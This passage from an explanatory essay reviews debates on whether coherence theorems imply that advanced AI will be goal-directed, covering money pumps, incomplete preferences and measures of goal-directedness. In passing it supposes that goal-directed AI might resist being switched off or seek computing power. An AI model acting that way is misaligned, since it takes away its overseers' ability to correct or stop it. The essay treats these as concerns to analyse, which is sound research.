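Demski agreed that Shah's question about layers fairly described where they differed, but he had a different idea of what the theory was for. In computer security, people look for an argument that a system is safe that depends on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. They rarely try to predict exactly what an attacker will do. Shah replied that the assumptions would have to be about the system actually built, and that a vague theory several layers away would make them hard even to state.

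Filan later judged that Ngo's post had been worth writing but was not fit for purpose, because its readers had taken "realism" to mean different things. Shah assumed that if realism was false, a theory of rationality would be about as precise as a theory of liberalism. Demski assumed it would be about as precise as population genetics, which is highly mathematical. Demski could therefore reject realism and remain quite hopeful about theory, a combination that made little sense to Shah.

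*Something like realism about rationality* distinguishes Ngo's original doubt that such a theory exists from Shah's doubt that finding one would help. It also suggests that Shah's argument needs a further step, namely that even a precise theory of how to build an agent from the ground up may be hard to apply to an AI system that nobody built using the theory. Kosoy's comparison with cryptography is weakest here, because cryptographers choose their protocols so that the proofs will apply to them, while developers who use deep learning train a network and then try to find out what they have made. The coherence arguments seemed to offer a way around this problem, because they were supposed to apply to any sufficiently capable agent, however it was made.

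## Can behaviour show that an agent is incoherent?

Yudkowsky predicts that advanced AI will appear coherent to people who observe it. This prediction has content only if some observable behaviour would contradict it, such as a machine paying for a series of trades that ends with the item it started with. In 2018 Rohin Shah argued that no behaviour contradicts the prediction unless we add assumptions that the coherence theorems don't supply.

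### The robot that only twitches

Shah starts from an agent's policy, which is a complete rule for what it does next after any history of events. Write *h* for the history so far and *a* for an action the agent could take. Now give the agent this utility function:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy chooses *a* after *h*, and 0 if it doesn't

For any policy, there is a utility function that assigns 1 to each step at which an agent follows the policy and 0 to each step at which it departs from it. Following the policy maximises expected utility under this function, so every agent maximises expected utility for some utility function.

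Shah's example is a robot that only twitches, because a random number generator controls its motors. The function gives the highest score to each twitch at the moment it happens. If the robot breaks down, then the function must have given the highest score to breaking down at exactly that moment. A robot that was trying to twitch as much as possible might guard its power supply and resist being switched off, but the random robot does neither. Nobody could money-pump it either, because it doesn't seem to have any preferences to exploit.

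A co-author of an earlier paper that used the same construction pointed out a small gap in it. If the agent's world can end early, the agent might score more 1s overall by departing from the policy once and surviving longer. A function that gives only 0s after the first departure closes the gap. Shah had assumed that the world never ends, and he thought either version worked in that case.

Shah thinks of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a way to shorten a description of an agent's choices. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A list of what the agent would choose from each pair has 45 entries, but if its choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes contains the same information. If the agent also chooses between lotteries over those outcomes and satisfies the theorem's axioms, ten numbers are enough to determine every choice, even though there are infinitely many pairs.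 The theorem allows any ten numbers, but how dangerous an AI is depends on which outcomes get the high ones.

He also asks us to imagine a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything perfectly. A dangerous AI would presumably still be dangerous there. But it would have no use for probabilities, so transitivity is almost all that is left of the axioms. It is hard to believe that a machine would try to take over the world just because it prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C.

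A related worry is that an AI would cause a catastrophe if it maximised a utility function that was even slightly wrong, but this depends on the type of mistake. Shah's kind of function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest. If someone wrongly gives a 1 to a history in which he stubs his toe, the worst result is a stubbed toe. The worry makes sense for functions that are wrong about something broad, such as whether people care if their experiences are real, and those functions already describe goals.

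The construction shows only that we can't conclude a system is goal-directed from the fact that some utility function fits its behaviour, so the theorems alone do not entail goal-directedness. Advanced AI may still have goals, and Shah thought people would probably build systems that do. He also expected that a system with an explicit utility function inside it would usually be goal-directed, because the function would have to be fairly simple. He agreed that nobody would want to build a machine that understood the world perfectly and only twitched, but an argument that uses this fact about what people want no longer relies on the theorems alone.

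In a review of Shah's essay, Vanessa Kosoy accepted the central point but thought he had refuted something Yudkowsky never claimed. She read Yudkowsky as saying that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility maximisation is the right mathematics for it. Shah answered objections like this by saying that readers came away believing the stronger claim, whether or not anyone had intended it. Kosoy's reading may well be the fairer one, but someone still has to argue that the agent is goal-directed.

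A much later comment on the essay tries to do so by returning to the idea that training removes wasteful behaviour. If developers grade a system by its results, training should remove a preference for circular histories along with any ordinary circular preferences. Evolution seems to have done something similar to animals, which mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. A reply to the comment accepts this but denies that it conflicts with Shah. The case for alarm needs reasons to think both that an AI will care about outcomes and that a capable agent which cares about outcomes is dangerous. Training is a good reason to expect the first, but it is also a fact about how people build AI, which is the kind of assumption Shah said the argument needs.

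### Preferences at one moment, behaviour over time

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo concludes that Shah was broadly right, but that the issue is more complicated than Shah had suggested. Ngo first argues that the axioms apply to an agent's preferences at a single moment, over mutually exclusive outcomes. We can't watch someone choose between all the possible lotteries, and once she has received one outcome, her preferences about the rest may change. Someone who has just won a million dollars, for example, may care less about the next prize. Most of the preferences the axioms cover are therefore hypothetical. Yudkowsky's claim is about observed behaviour over time, and the axioms don't define coherence for such behaviour.

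Ngo tried two definitions to fill the gap. In one, an outcome is a world-state, the condition of the world at one moment, and in the other it is a world-trajectory, the world's history from beginning to end. They lead to very different judgements of the traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco.

Suppose first that she cares about world-states. Let V(F), V(J) and V(B) be the value to her of being in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley, including the expected value of the best things she could do from there. Let *c* be what $50 is worth to her. If she could have stayed put each time, her three choices tell us that:

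V(J) − *c* ≥ V(F)

V(B) − *c* ≥ V(J)

V(F) − *c* ≥ V(B)

Adding the three lines cancels the values of the cities and leaves −3*c* ≥ 0. This is impossible if the money is worth anything to her, so no utility function over world-states fits her behaviour. On this definition she is incoherent, as Yudkowsky intended.

Now suppose she cares about world-trajectories, and assigns a utility of 1 to every history in which she makes this trip at these prices and 0 to every other history. Each $50 takes her one step further along a history she values, so all three choices are optimal. Utilities can be assigned this way for any series of choices, so on this definition no behaviour is incoherent. Such preferences needn't be strange. Katja Grace of AI Impacts points out that people pay to get to Paris and then pay again to get home, and the airline hasn't exploited them.

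The problem with trajectories is now familiar enough that *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) mentions it in passing, in a survey of related fields. Yudkowsky uses the round trip as an example of incoherence, so Ngo infers that he must be thinking of utility functions over world-states. But no coherence theorem requires an agent's utility function to be over world-states, so we need some other reason to expect an advanced AI to have one of that kind.

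### Can the traveller return to the same place?

Ngo then argues that world-states don't work very well either. First, no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, and a person's utility function may change because of blackmail or brain damage. He is willing to ignore this for highly capable AI because it would have good reason to protect its current goals.

He thinks a more important problem is that defining goals over world-states excludes some natural ones. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years. Her goal is about the whole period, so the state of the world in the thousandth year doesn't settle whether she succeeded. Perhaps nobody opened the book in year 412 and no record of this survives, or someone forged the records. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from start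 to finish, and who wouldn't be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

Much of ordinary morality also depends on how a result came about. Someone who cares about keeping her promises reasons this way, and Ngo thinks almost everyone does at least some of the time. How a result comes about also matters for the design of AI. The researcher Eric Drexler has proposed replacing a single general agent with many AI services that each work within limits on time and resources, and we can't express such limits in terms of single world-states.

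One could object that, according to physics, the present state of the universe contains enough information to reconstruct its past, so even the author's goal is really about the final state. Ngo replies that our expectations of advanced AI shouldn't depend on such fine details of physics. If the objection succeeded, preferences over world-states would have all the problems of preferences over trajectories, because each final state would correspond to a whole history.

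His last objection is that the traveller never returns to her original state. She is slightly older, perhaps sunburnt, and now remembers San Jose and Berkeley, and the sun has moved. If we call her new state F′, she paid to go from F to J, from J to B, and from B to F′. A ranking with F′ at the top and F at the bottom fits all three choices. The last line of my inequalities above should have contained V(F′), and then nothing cancels.

 

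Ngo thinks her memories have to count as part of the state. An agent may sensibly leave a good place, look at a bad one and come back, because it has learned something. If we left memories out of the state, we would have to call this exploration incoherent.

With people, we usually get round this difficulty by ignoring small differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and then accepts the same offer a second later, we take this as a sign of inconsistency. Strictly speaking, the offers were different, because accepting the second one left him with an ice cream and a memory of having refused one, but we assume he doesn't care about that. One suggestion in the philosophy of decision theory is to ask people whether they regarded the two options as different. This works only if their answers are reliable, and needing those answers means that the behaviour wasn't enough to show inconsistency.

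Ngo concluded that Yudkowsky's claim has content only if it is about outcomes sorted by the features humans find important, and leaves out goals that extend over time. But the theorems allow an agent to care intensely about the pattern of static on a television, so an agent that looks incoherent under our sorting may not be losing anything it values. He thought it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective and allows for all the goals people actually have.

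Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident the two definitions were useful, though he still stood by the post's general argument. That seems reasonable, because the main point doesn't depend on the definitions. Anyone who calls observed behaviour incoherent has to decide which differences between outcomes matter to the agent. We can usually do this for other people because we know a lot about what they care about. For an unfamiliar AI we have to guess, although we may be able to test the guess.

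### Limiting agents to simple goals

Shah's utility function fits the twitching robot, but only because it contains a full record of what the robot does. An obvious response is to rule out such functions as too complicated. Kosoy agreed that expected utility maximisation is an empty description without further limits, and thought that restricting which utility functions an agent can have would help.

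Ronny Fernandez develops a version of this idea in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, suggesting that a system is goal-directed if the shortest computer program that predicts its behaviour treats it as an expected utility maximiser. A program that prints "twitch" repeatedly would predict the twitching robot. So would a program that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the one that best satisfies a utility function that favours twitching, but this program would be much longer and predict nothing extra. A chess program is different, at least for a person with little time, who will predict its moves better by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code by hand.

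The length of a program depends on the programming language, but Fernandez notes that switching languages changes the comparison by at most a fixed amount. He also thinks this is the kind of goal-directedness that should worry us. If the best way to predict a system is to imagine pursuing its goal ourselves, we should expect it to seek computing power and avoid being switched off, as we would in its position.

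A co-author of the earlier paper had made a similar argument about complexity. An agent that reacted arbitrarily to every possible history would need an enormous table to store its reactions. Even if it observes only one of two things at each step, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible series of observations after 300 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody can build such an agent, but as Shah pointed out, the twitching robot is easy to build. Physical limits therefore rule out most but not all aimless policies.

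Shah objected to Fernandez's proposal on different grounds, saying that many people's best model of their laptop is that it is trying to do something, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. One reply was that the definition is also meant to count a mouse as goal-directed, without implying that mice are dangerous. On this view, a system becomes more dangerous as the best model of it describes a more powerful optimiser. Another commenter doubted that the definition would be much use in practice, because we would have to work out how an AI behaves to find out whether an expected utility maximiser is the best model of it, and we could then check directly whether it deceives people.

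*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had already turned a similar idea into a calculation. It describes a system either as a device, by its response to each input, or as an agent, by the goal it pursues. A falling stone is simpler to describe as a device, because a goal of reaching the ground wouldn't explain its parabolic path. A neural network that plays Go is simpler to describe by the goal of winning than by a long list of its internal numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

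An observer who begins by thinking the two kinds of description equally likely can compare them using Bayes' rule:

P(agent, given the behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

Here M(agent) is the average probability that the agent descriptions assign to what the system did, with each description weighted by how plausible it was before the behaviour was observed. M(device) is the same average for the device descriptions.

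Orseau and his co-authors tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They calculated whether the triangle was more likely to be a device, which would choose each move according to its last move and what was in front of it, or an agent, which would head for one of the balloons and sometimes make mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by more than 900 to one. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36, the calculation still strongly favoured an agent, because a device was unlikely to end up there. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured a device by more than a hundred million to one. The calculation also favoured a device when the triangle followed the walls, and when it made 100 random moves, where the probability of a device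 was 92 per cent.

The circling triangle is the closest thing in these experiments to the traveller in California. The method classifies it as probably not pursuing any of the four goals, rather than as an agent with incoherent preferences. This seems a more natural conclusion about many machines, and it suggests that circular behaviour may be better evidence about whether something has goals than about whether its goals are consistent.

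The answer still depends on which possibilities the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned and went to the green one. The calculation strongly favoured an agent if it allowed agents to change goals on the way, but favoured a device if it assumed they kept the same goal throughout.

A deeper difficulty arises if the observer counts every possible computer program as a device and treats shorter programs as more likely. One of those programs can take any goal, work out what an agent with that goal would do, and do it. Any agent is then also a fairly short device, so the evidence can favour the agent description by only a limited amount. The observer could penalise programs that take a long time to run, but then almost everything might look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest offsetting this by penalising complicated goals more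 heavily, which is another choice that the behaviour doesn't determine.

We also can't use simplicity to work out which goal an agent has unless we know something about how well it pursues its goals. A mouse that always runs to the cheese may want cheese and be good at getting it, or it may want to avoid cheese and always fail. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone doesn't determine how to divide a policy into a goal and a method of planning. They also show that preferring simple explanations doesn't distinguish the true division from others that would lead to very bad results if we acted on them. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help either. We need to assume something about how the agent's choices relate to what it wants, and we can't get that assumption from observation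 alone.

Appealing to simplicity therefore restores much of what Shah's construction took away, because it gives people a reason to say that the chess program has goals and the twitching robot doesn't. But it doesn't restore the original argument that goal-directedness follows from intelligence. For that, someone would have to show that a goal is the simplest explanation of what advanced AI systems do. Fernandez expected this to be true of most systems more intelligent than we are, but he left the argument for later.

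### What would the agent have done otherwise?

We can also make the description less empty by looking at what an agent would do in situations that didn't arise. To find out whether the traveller enjoys the round trip, we can ask whether she would still pay for it if she could stay in San Francisco for free, or whether she would take a cheaper route to Berkeley. The sightseer and the person with circular preferences might have bought the same three tickets, but they might choose differently in these situations.

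Questions about hypothetical behaviour don't rule out Shah's utility function on their own. The function assigns a number to every action after every possible history, including histories that never happen, so it fits the agent's hypothetical behaviour as well as its actual behaviour. The questions help only if we also require the utility function to depend on the results of actions and not on the actions themselves.

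*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical example of this. A mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and walks towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The paper measures how much better we can predict the mouse's movements by supposing that it has a goal than by guessing at random. It scores a prediction by the average natural logarithm of the probability the prediction gave to what the mouse did. A random guess gives each direction a probability of one half and scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The best prediction based on a goal of getting cheese gives a probability of 0.8 to walking towards it, and scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have the highest possible goal-directedness, 0.69.

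But if the goal can be about the mouse's own movements, every policy without randomness gets the highest score. This is Shah's problem again, and MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by considering only goals about other things, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They mention a penalty for complicated utility functions as an alternative. Because of this problem, they think we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

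A further experiment made a goal easier to reach by enlarging the target area in a small grid. The score for pursuing that goal fell, even though the policy was still optimal, because more policies would have done well without being directed at the goal. Success is better evidence of a goal when most other ways of behaving would have failed. Calculating the score requires running other policies in the same environment, so a record of what the system did isn't enough.

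Choosing which results to consider remains a problem. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. All three goals may predict the same path. We could swap in another piece of cheese or some other food, but there is always a more specific goal that the tests so far haven't distinguished from the one we have in mind. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a certain model fits a system. This is true, but a model that predicts what an AI will do in new situations is still useful, even if another observer might describe the AI's goals more finely.

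*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. If we rebuilt the maze so that turning left led away from the cheese, a mouse that wants cheese would adapt, while the twitching robot would go on twitching. The definition captures why it is wrong to say that the robot has a goal. But meeting the definition doesn't show that the mouse's goals are consistent, because an agent with circular preferences could also adapt to a new maze.

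We could test for consistency using the hypothetical preferences that von Neumann and Morgenstern had in mind. Suppose we could find out, before the traveller leaves home, which holiday she would choose from each pair of three complete holidays. If she would choose the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first, then no utilities for the three holidays fit her choices, even though each holiday is a whole trajectory. She could still reply that a seaside holiday chosen over the mountains is a different outcome from the same holiday chosen over a city. But if we decide beforehand that the rejected alternative is not part of the outcome, we can discover that she is incoherent.

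Shah accepted that expected utility maximisation is no longer an empty description once we know how an agent would behave in hypothetical situations. One reviewer of his essay thought he had made the theorems sound less useful than they are, because in practice we often know what resources a system has and what it uses them for. Even a bacterium searching for food has limited energy, and the theorems may help us work out how it should use that energy. Shah agreed that the necessary assumptions are often easy to make about a particular system, but he objected to an abstract argument based only on the system's intelligence.

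AI developers are better placed to test for incoherence than anyone who studies people. They can copy a program, return it to an earlier state and offer it a different choice, and it will have no memory of the first offer. This deals with much of Ngo's worry about the traveller who never gets back to quite the same state. The developers still have to decide which outcomes to treat as the same, but they can state that decision and check whether the system's choices are coherent under it. They also need a system that already exists, whereas the coherence arguments were appealing because they seemed to apply to machines nobody had built yet.

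## Must an incoherent agent lose out?

Suppose developers run such a test and find that a system's preferences break one of the axioms. Yudkowsky would expect the system to lose out as a result, and would therefore expect further training to remove the fault. In a 2023 online essay, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that nobody had proved that such a system must lose out. AI safety writers had claimed for about fifteen years that, according to "coherence theorems", an agent must either act like an expected utility maximiser or be liable to follow dominated strategies. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and concluded that none of them establishes this.

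### What the theorems leave out

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve trades, losses or dominated strategies, so it gives no reason to think that an agent that breaks an axiom will lose out. The same is true of Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they are about beliefs, and an agent with coherent probabilities can still have circular preferences.

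The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky treated as the real case for expected utility, comes closest. Suppose someone has to decide what to take on a walk, and the numbers show how good each result would be for her:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 3 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 4 |
| Heavy coat | 1 | 1 |

Taking the coat is a dominated strategy, because the umbrella is better whether or not it rains. Taking the umbrella maximises her expected utility if the probability of rain is above 40 per cent, and taking nothing does if it is below. The theorem generalises this. Roughly, a policy avoids being dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some set of probabilities.

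This theorem links dominated strategies to expected utility, but it assumes a table like this one. An agent that can put a number in every cell already has complete and transitive preferences. Thornley points out that the proof treats each policy as a list of numbers, which an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have.

The case for the axioms therefore rests mainly on money pumps. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses them to defend all four axioms in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete. The circular pizza trades don't establish transitivity without that assumption, because they only count against strict preferences that run in a circle, while the transitivity axiom also covers indifference. If the argument for completeness fails, that also weakens the arguments for the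 other three axioms.

### The egg and the album

Completeness can seem too obvious to need an argument. An agent always has to choose something, and if it sometimes picks X over Y and sometimes Y over X, we might call it indifferent between them.

Thornley replies that there are two ways to have no preference. Someone offered a choice between two pots of $10 each will not care which she gets. If adding a dollar to one pot makes her prefer it, she was indifferent. She may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg might not make her prefer it to the album. If so, she has a preferential gap. No utility function fits her preferences, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, yet she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

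The money pump against such preferences comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Call the egg with a dollar A, the egg alone A-minus, and the album B. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. It starts with A. Someone offers to swap A for B, and then B for A-minus. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it might accept both and end up with the egg but not the dollar. It could have kept the dollar as well, so it has followed a dominated strategy.

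In the pizza example, the customer preferred each new slice to the last. Here the agent can refuse either swap without going against any preference, so its preferences allow the loss but don't force it. Thornley suggests that the agent could protect itself by never choosing an option that is worse than one it turned down earlier. When it swaps A for B, it turns down A. Since A-minus is worse than A, an agent following this rule refuses the second swap. It ends up with the album, which it doesn't consider worse than what it had.

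Thornley proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A in order to reach a choice between B and C. It would not have done this if both were worse than A, so at least one of them isn't. If B is worse than A, the rule tells the agent to take C. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and the agent would not have turned down A.

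The rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down and to look ahead. One of Thornley's commenters described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it might take C, then pay a penny to move up to B and another to move up to A. It could have taken A at the start and kept both pennies. Thornley answered that an agent with foresight would see that choosing C leads to A minus two pennies, and would take A straight away. If the agent lacks foresight, he thinks we should blame the loss on its ignorance rather than its preferences.

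That is reasonable if we want to know whether the preferences are defective. But an agent with complete and transitive preferences can get through a series of simple swaps safely without memory or foresight. If it never accepts anything worse than what it is holding, it can't end up with something worse than it started with. This is a real advantage. Another commenter concluded, and Thornley agreed, that one either assumes all the axioms, or assumes one fewer and adds foresight, knowledge of the trades and a special rule.

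### Should the past matter?

Gustafsson told Thornley that his objection was about the agent's reasons, not its memory. Once the agent holds the album, he argued, it has no reason to refuse the egg, because it can no longer get the egg with the dollar, and the egg alone is no worse than anything it can still get. In his book he defends a general principle, decision-tree separability, which requires a rational agent to ignore options it has already passed up. Thornley's rule violates this principle, so Gustafsson thinks a rational agent can't use it.

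Philosophers call making a plan and sticking to it "resolute choice". Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that it matters little to an engineer whether resolute choice is irrational in Gustafsson's sense, as long as artificial agents can do it, which they obviously can.

Thornley and Gustafsson are answering different questions, and Thornley's is the relevant one for predicting what AI systems will do. A training process that scores the agent on a whole series of trades would penalize it for ending up with the egg alone. Training could fix this by giving the agent a preference between eggs and albums, or by making it stick to its plans. We can't use Gustafsson's principle to predict which of these changes training would produce first.

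### A quarrel over a label?

Rohin Shah thought Thornley had made a good point under a misleading title. Shah gave a theorem of his own to show that coherence theorems exist. In it, an agent has an amount it would pay to move from any state of the world to any other. If no money pump works on the agent, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepted the proof but said it only rules out circular preferences, which is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. As Shah had pointed out, the theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every possible move.

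Shah then agreed that there are no coherence theorems if a theorem has to get from "no dominated strategies" to expected utility without other assumptions. He found that an odd definition, since people who describe a theorem in English always leave out some of its assumptions. By the end they agreed on the mathematics and were mostly arguing about whether earlier writers had made an error or a reasonable simplification. Whichever we call it, leaving out completeness did mislead people, because it is such an important assumption.

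Yudkowsky was less conciliatory and offered to complete the theorem himself. He said that whenever an agent had no preference between two things, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him build a money pump, and the agent wouldn't object. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule would object to the swap that completes the pump. Yudkowsky then said that nobody can exploit a rock either, because it has no preferences. He asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future, can't be seen as maximising expected utility, and still isn't dominated, and he asked what it would do.

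Another commenter suggested an agent that collects apples and bananas and follows Thornley's rule. It prefers one basket to another only if the first has at least as many of each fruit and more of one. It might swap three apples for two bananas, but if it does, it will never afterwards settle for two apples. The commenter asked how an expected utility maximiser would beat this agent if both were placed in the same world and made more intelligent. This is a better challenge than asking for another theorem, because an agent that avoids every dominated strategy could still do either badly or perfectly well against a competitor.

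Thornley conceded in these exchanges that people who tried to build the most powerful agent they could, without understanding it precisely, could well get something very close to an expected utility maximiser. He mainly wanted to refute the idea that an agent which started out with incomplete preferences would later be driven to complete them.

### A pizza contract

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, once thought that incomplete preferences were harmless. In *Why Subagents?* (2019) he argued that we can think of an agent with such preferences as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function, that trades only if no member objects. Nate Soares of MIRI later persuaded him that such a committee passes up guaranteed gains, and wrote up their conversation as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Wentworth returned to the subject when Thornley entered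 a competition with a plan to make AI safer by using incomplete preferences.

Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine themselves choosing a pizza together. Three of the toppings have these utilities for them:

| | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and Lorell vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni.

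Suppose they expect to face one of these two situations, each with probability one half. If they keep their vetoes, they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which gives Wentworth an expected utility of 1.5 and Lorell 2. If they instead sign a contract beforehand in which each gives up his veto, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. Wentworth's expected utility is then 2 and Lorell's is 2.5, so both are better off. Under the contract, the committee acts as if it preferred pepperoni to anchovy and anchovy to mushroom, and its preferences among these toppings are complete.

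The contract needs adjusting if one situation is more common than the other. If the chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni comes up three times as often as the other swap, Lorell would lose by always giving way. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. If there is only a one in three chance that Lorell has to give up his veto, they gain as much anchovy as they lose, and the contract again replaces some mushroom with pepperoni overall.

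They argue that such a deal is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. If an agent has no such trio of options, some utility function fits its preferences. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore has a reason to commit in advance to complete ones, which they consider bad news for any safety plan that relies on the preferences staying incomplete.

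They also list some weaknesses in the argument. One is that their committee, strangely, thinks about the future when it signs the contract but not when it trades. They suggest that a designer or the training process might do the planning and leave the agent to trade without looking ahead. Another is that the two members must agree about which offers are likely, or they may not find a contract they both want.

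Thornley replied in a comment that *Why Not Subagents?* considers only one way for an agent with incomplete preferences to decide, which he called a "myopic veto rule". He agreed that this rule leads to dominated strategies. For example, an agent that holds the egg might be able to swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. Under this rule, it will refuse the first swap and never get the dollar. But the agent could follow a different rule.

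An agent that compares whole plans could get all the benefits of the pizza contract without signing anything. It would choose to accept both trades because that plan gives a better lottery by both sets of utilities. It could still have a preferential gap between anchovy and pepperoni, and the gap might affect what it did in other situations, but here it would act exactly like an agent that had completed its preferences. One of Thornley's critics argued that an agent that might meet a great variety of trades would have to settle so many cases in advance that the difference would disappear.

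### Petersen's result

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formally answers both worries. He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even where its preferences would allow it to. He proposes a choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, which works much like Thornley's. The agent must pick, from the plans it now finds acceptable, one that was not worse than any of the others at an earlier point. The rule only breaks ties, so it never requires the agent to choose something it likes less.

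Petersen proves that this rule makes agents with incomplete preferences invulnerable, even when they are uncertain about what will happen. The proof covers agents that reconsider their plans at every step, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it. It also covers agents that reason backwards from their own predicted choices, for whom that condition isn't needed. He doesn't limit the size or complexity of the series of choices, and he assumes only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, which is weaker than full transitivity.

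The second worry is what Petersen calls trammelling, where repeated choices under the rule gradually reduce the agent's freedom until it acts as if its preferences were complete. In a part of the article written with Eric Chen, he argues that this doesn't happen to an agent that knows which choices it may face. They imagine a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it prefers hay, because it could have chosen either when it made its plan.

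Some trammelling can occur if the agent meets choices it had never thought of. An agent that has chosen the album over the egg with the dollar, and is then unexpectedly offered the egg alone, has to refuse, even though it has a preferential gap between the egg and the album. Petersen shows that this trammelling is limited if the agent can compare any two eggs and any two albums, but never an egg with an album. However many new choices turn up, there will always be some egg and some album that the agent can choose freely between.

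Wentworth objected that Petersen had only moved the trammelling to the beginning, because once the agent has picked a plan it behaves as if it had complete preferences consistent with that plan. Petersen answered that an agent which picks the album today might pick the egg if we offered it the same choice again, so we can't infer a preference from one decision. Petersen has shown that incomplete preferences needn't make an agent lose out, which was the point in dispute between Thornley and his critics. Whether an observer could tell such an agent from an expected utility maximiser is a separate question, which depends on how often the observer sees the agent start afresh.

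### Would an AI bother to avoid exploitation?

Thornley's critics and defenders mostly assumed that advanced AI would avoid being exploited. Adam Bales, then a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, doubts this in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). He breaks the argument into three claims: that anyone who violates an axiom is exploitable, that advanced AI won't be exploitable, and that it would be informative to learn that an AI acts as if it maximises expected utility. He thinks all three are false or unsupported.

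Against the first claim, he relies on continuity rather than completeness. He suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is to model how an AI will behave, though he doesn't argue for this in detail. Nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of something terrible, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 1 per cent or one in a billion. The agent gets something for its penny each time, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss, though its payments may seem excessive. Bales also gives an example of a capable AI that might behave this way. It cares about human suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer, and therefore considers the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad.

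His case against the second claim begins with institutions. Companies face fierce competition, but many of their boards decide by majority vote, and majorities can have circular preferences even if no member does. Suppose Alice ranks three options Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Companies keep voting this way, presumably because others rarely exploit these cycles or because voting has other advantages.

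Bales thinks the same could be true of AI. An exploitable preference harms an agent only if someone exploits it, and the exploiter would have to know about it and be able to offer the right trades. Coherent preferences also give little protection against the usual ways of taking advantage of someone, such as fraud and threats. The effort of making an AI perfectly coherent might be better spent on teaching it about the stock market, where people with more knowledge regularly take money from people with less. Full coherence would also take too much computation, as Yudkowsky had accepted.

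He adds a drawback for AI systems that help to train their successors. Suppose such a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To give its successor coherent preferences, it has to drop one of the three. If it drops the last, the successor might pay to get A instead of C. By the first system's standards, that is worse than wasting the money, because it prefers C to A. So an incoherent AI won't always prefer a coherent successor.

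Bales mentions only briefly that an agent can lose resources without anyone exploiting it, as Yudkowsky's traveller does through her taxi fares. But he is right that a competitive process removes a fault only if removing it is worth the trouble. A claim about all advanced agents then depends on whether that condition holds, which may differ from one system to the next.

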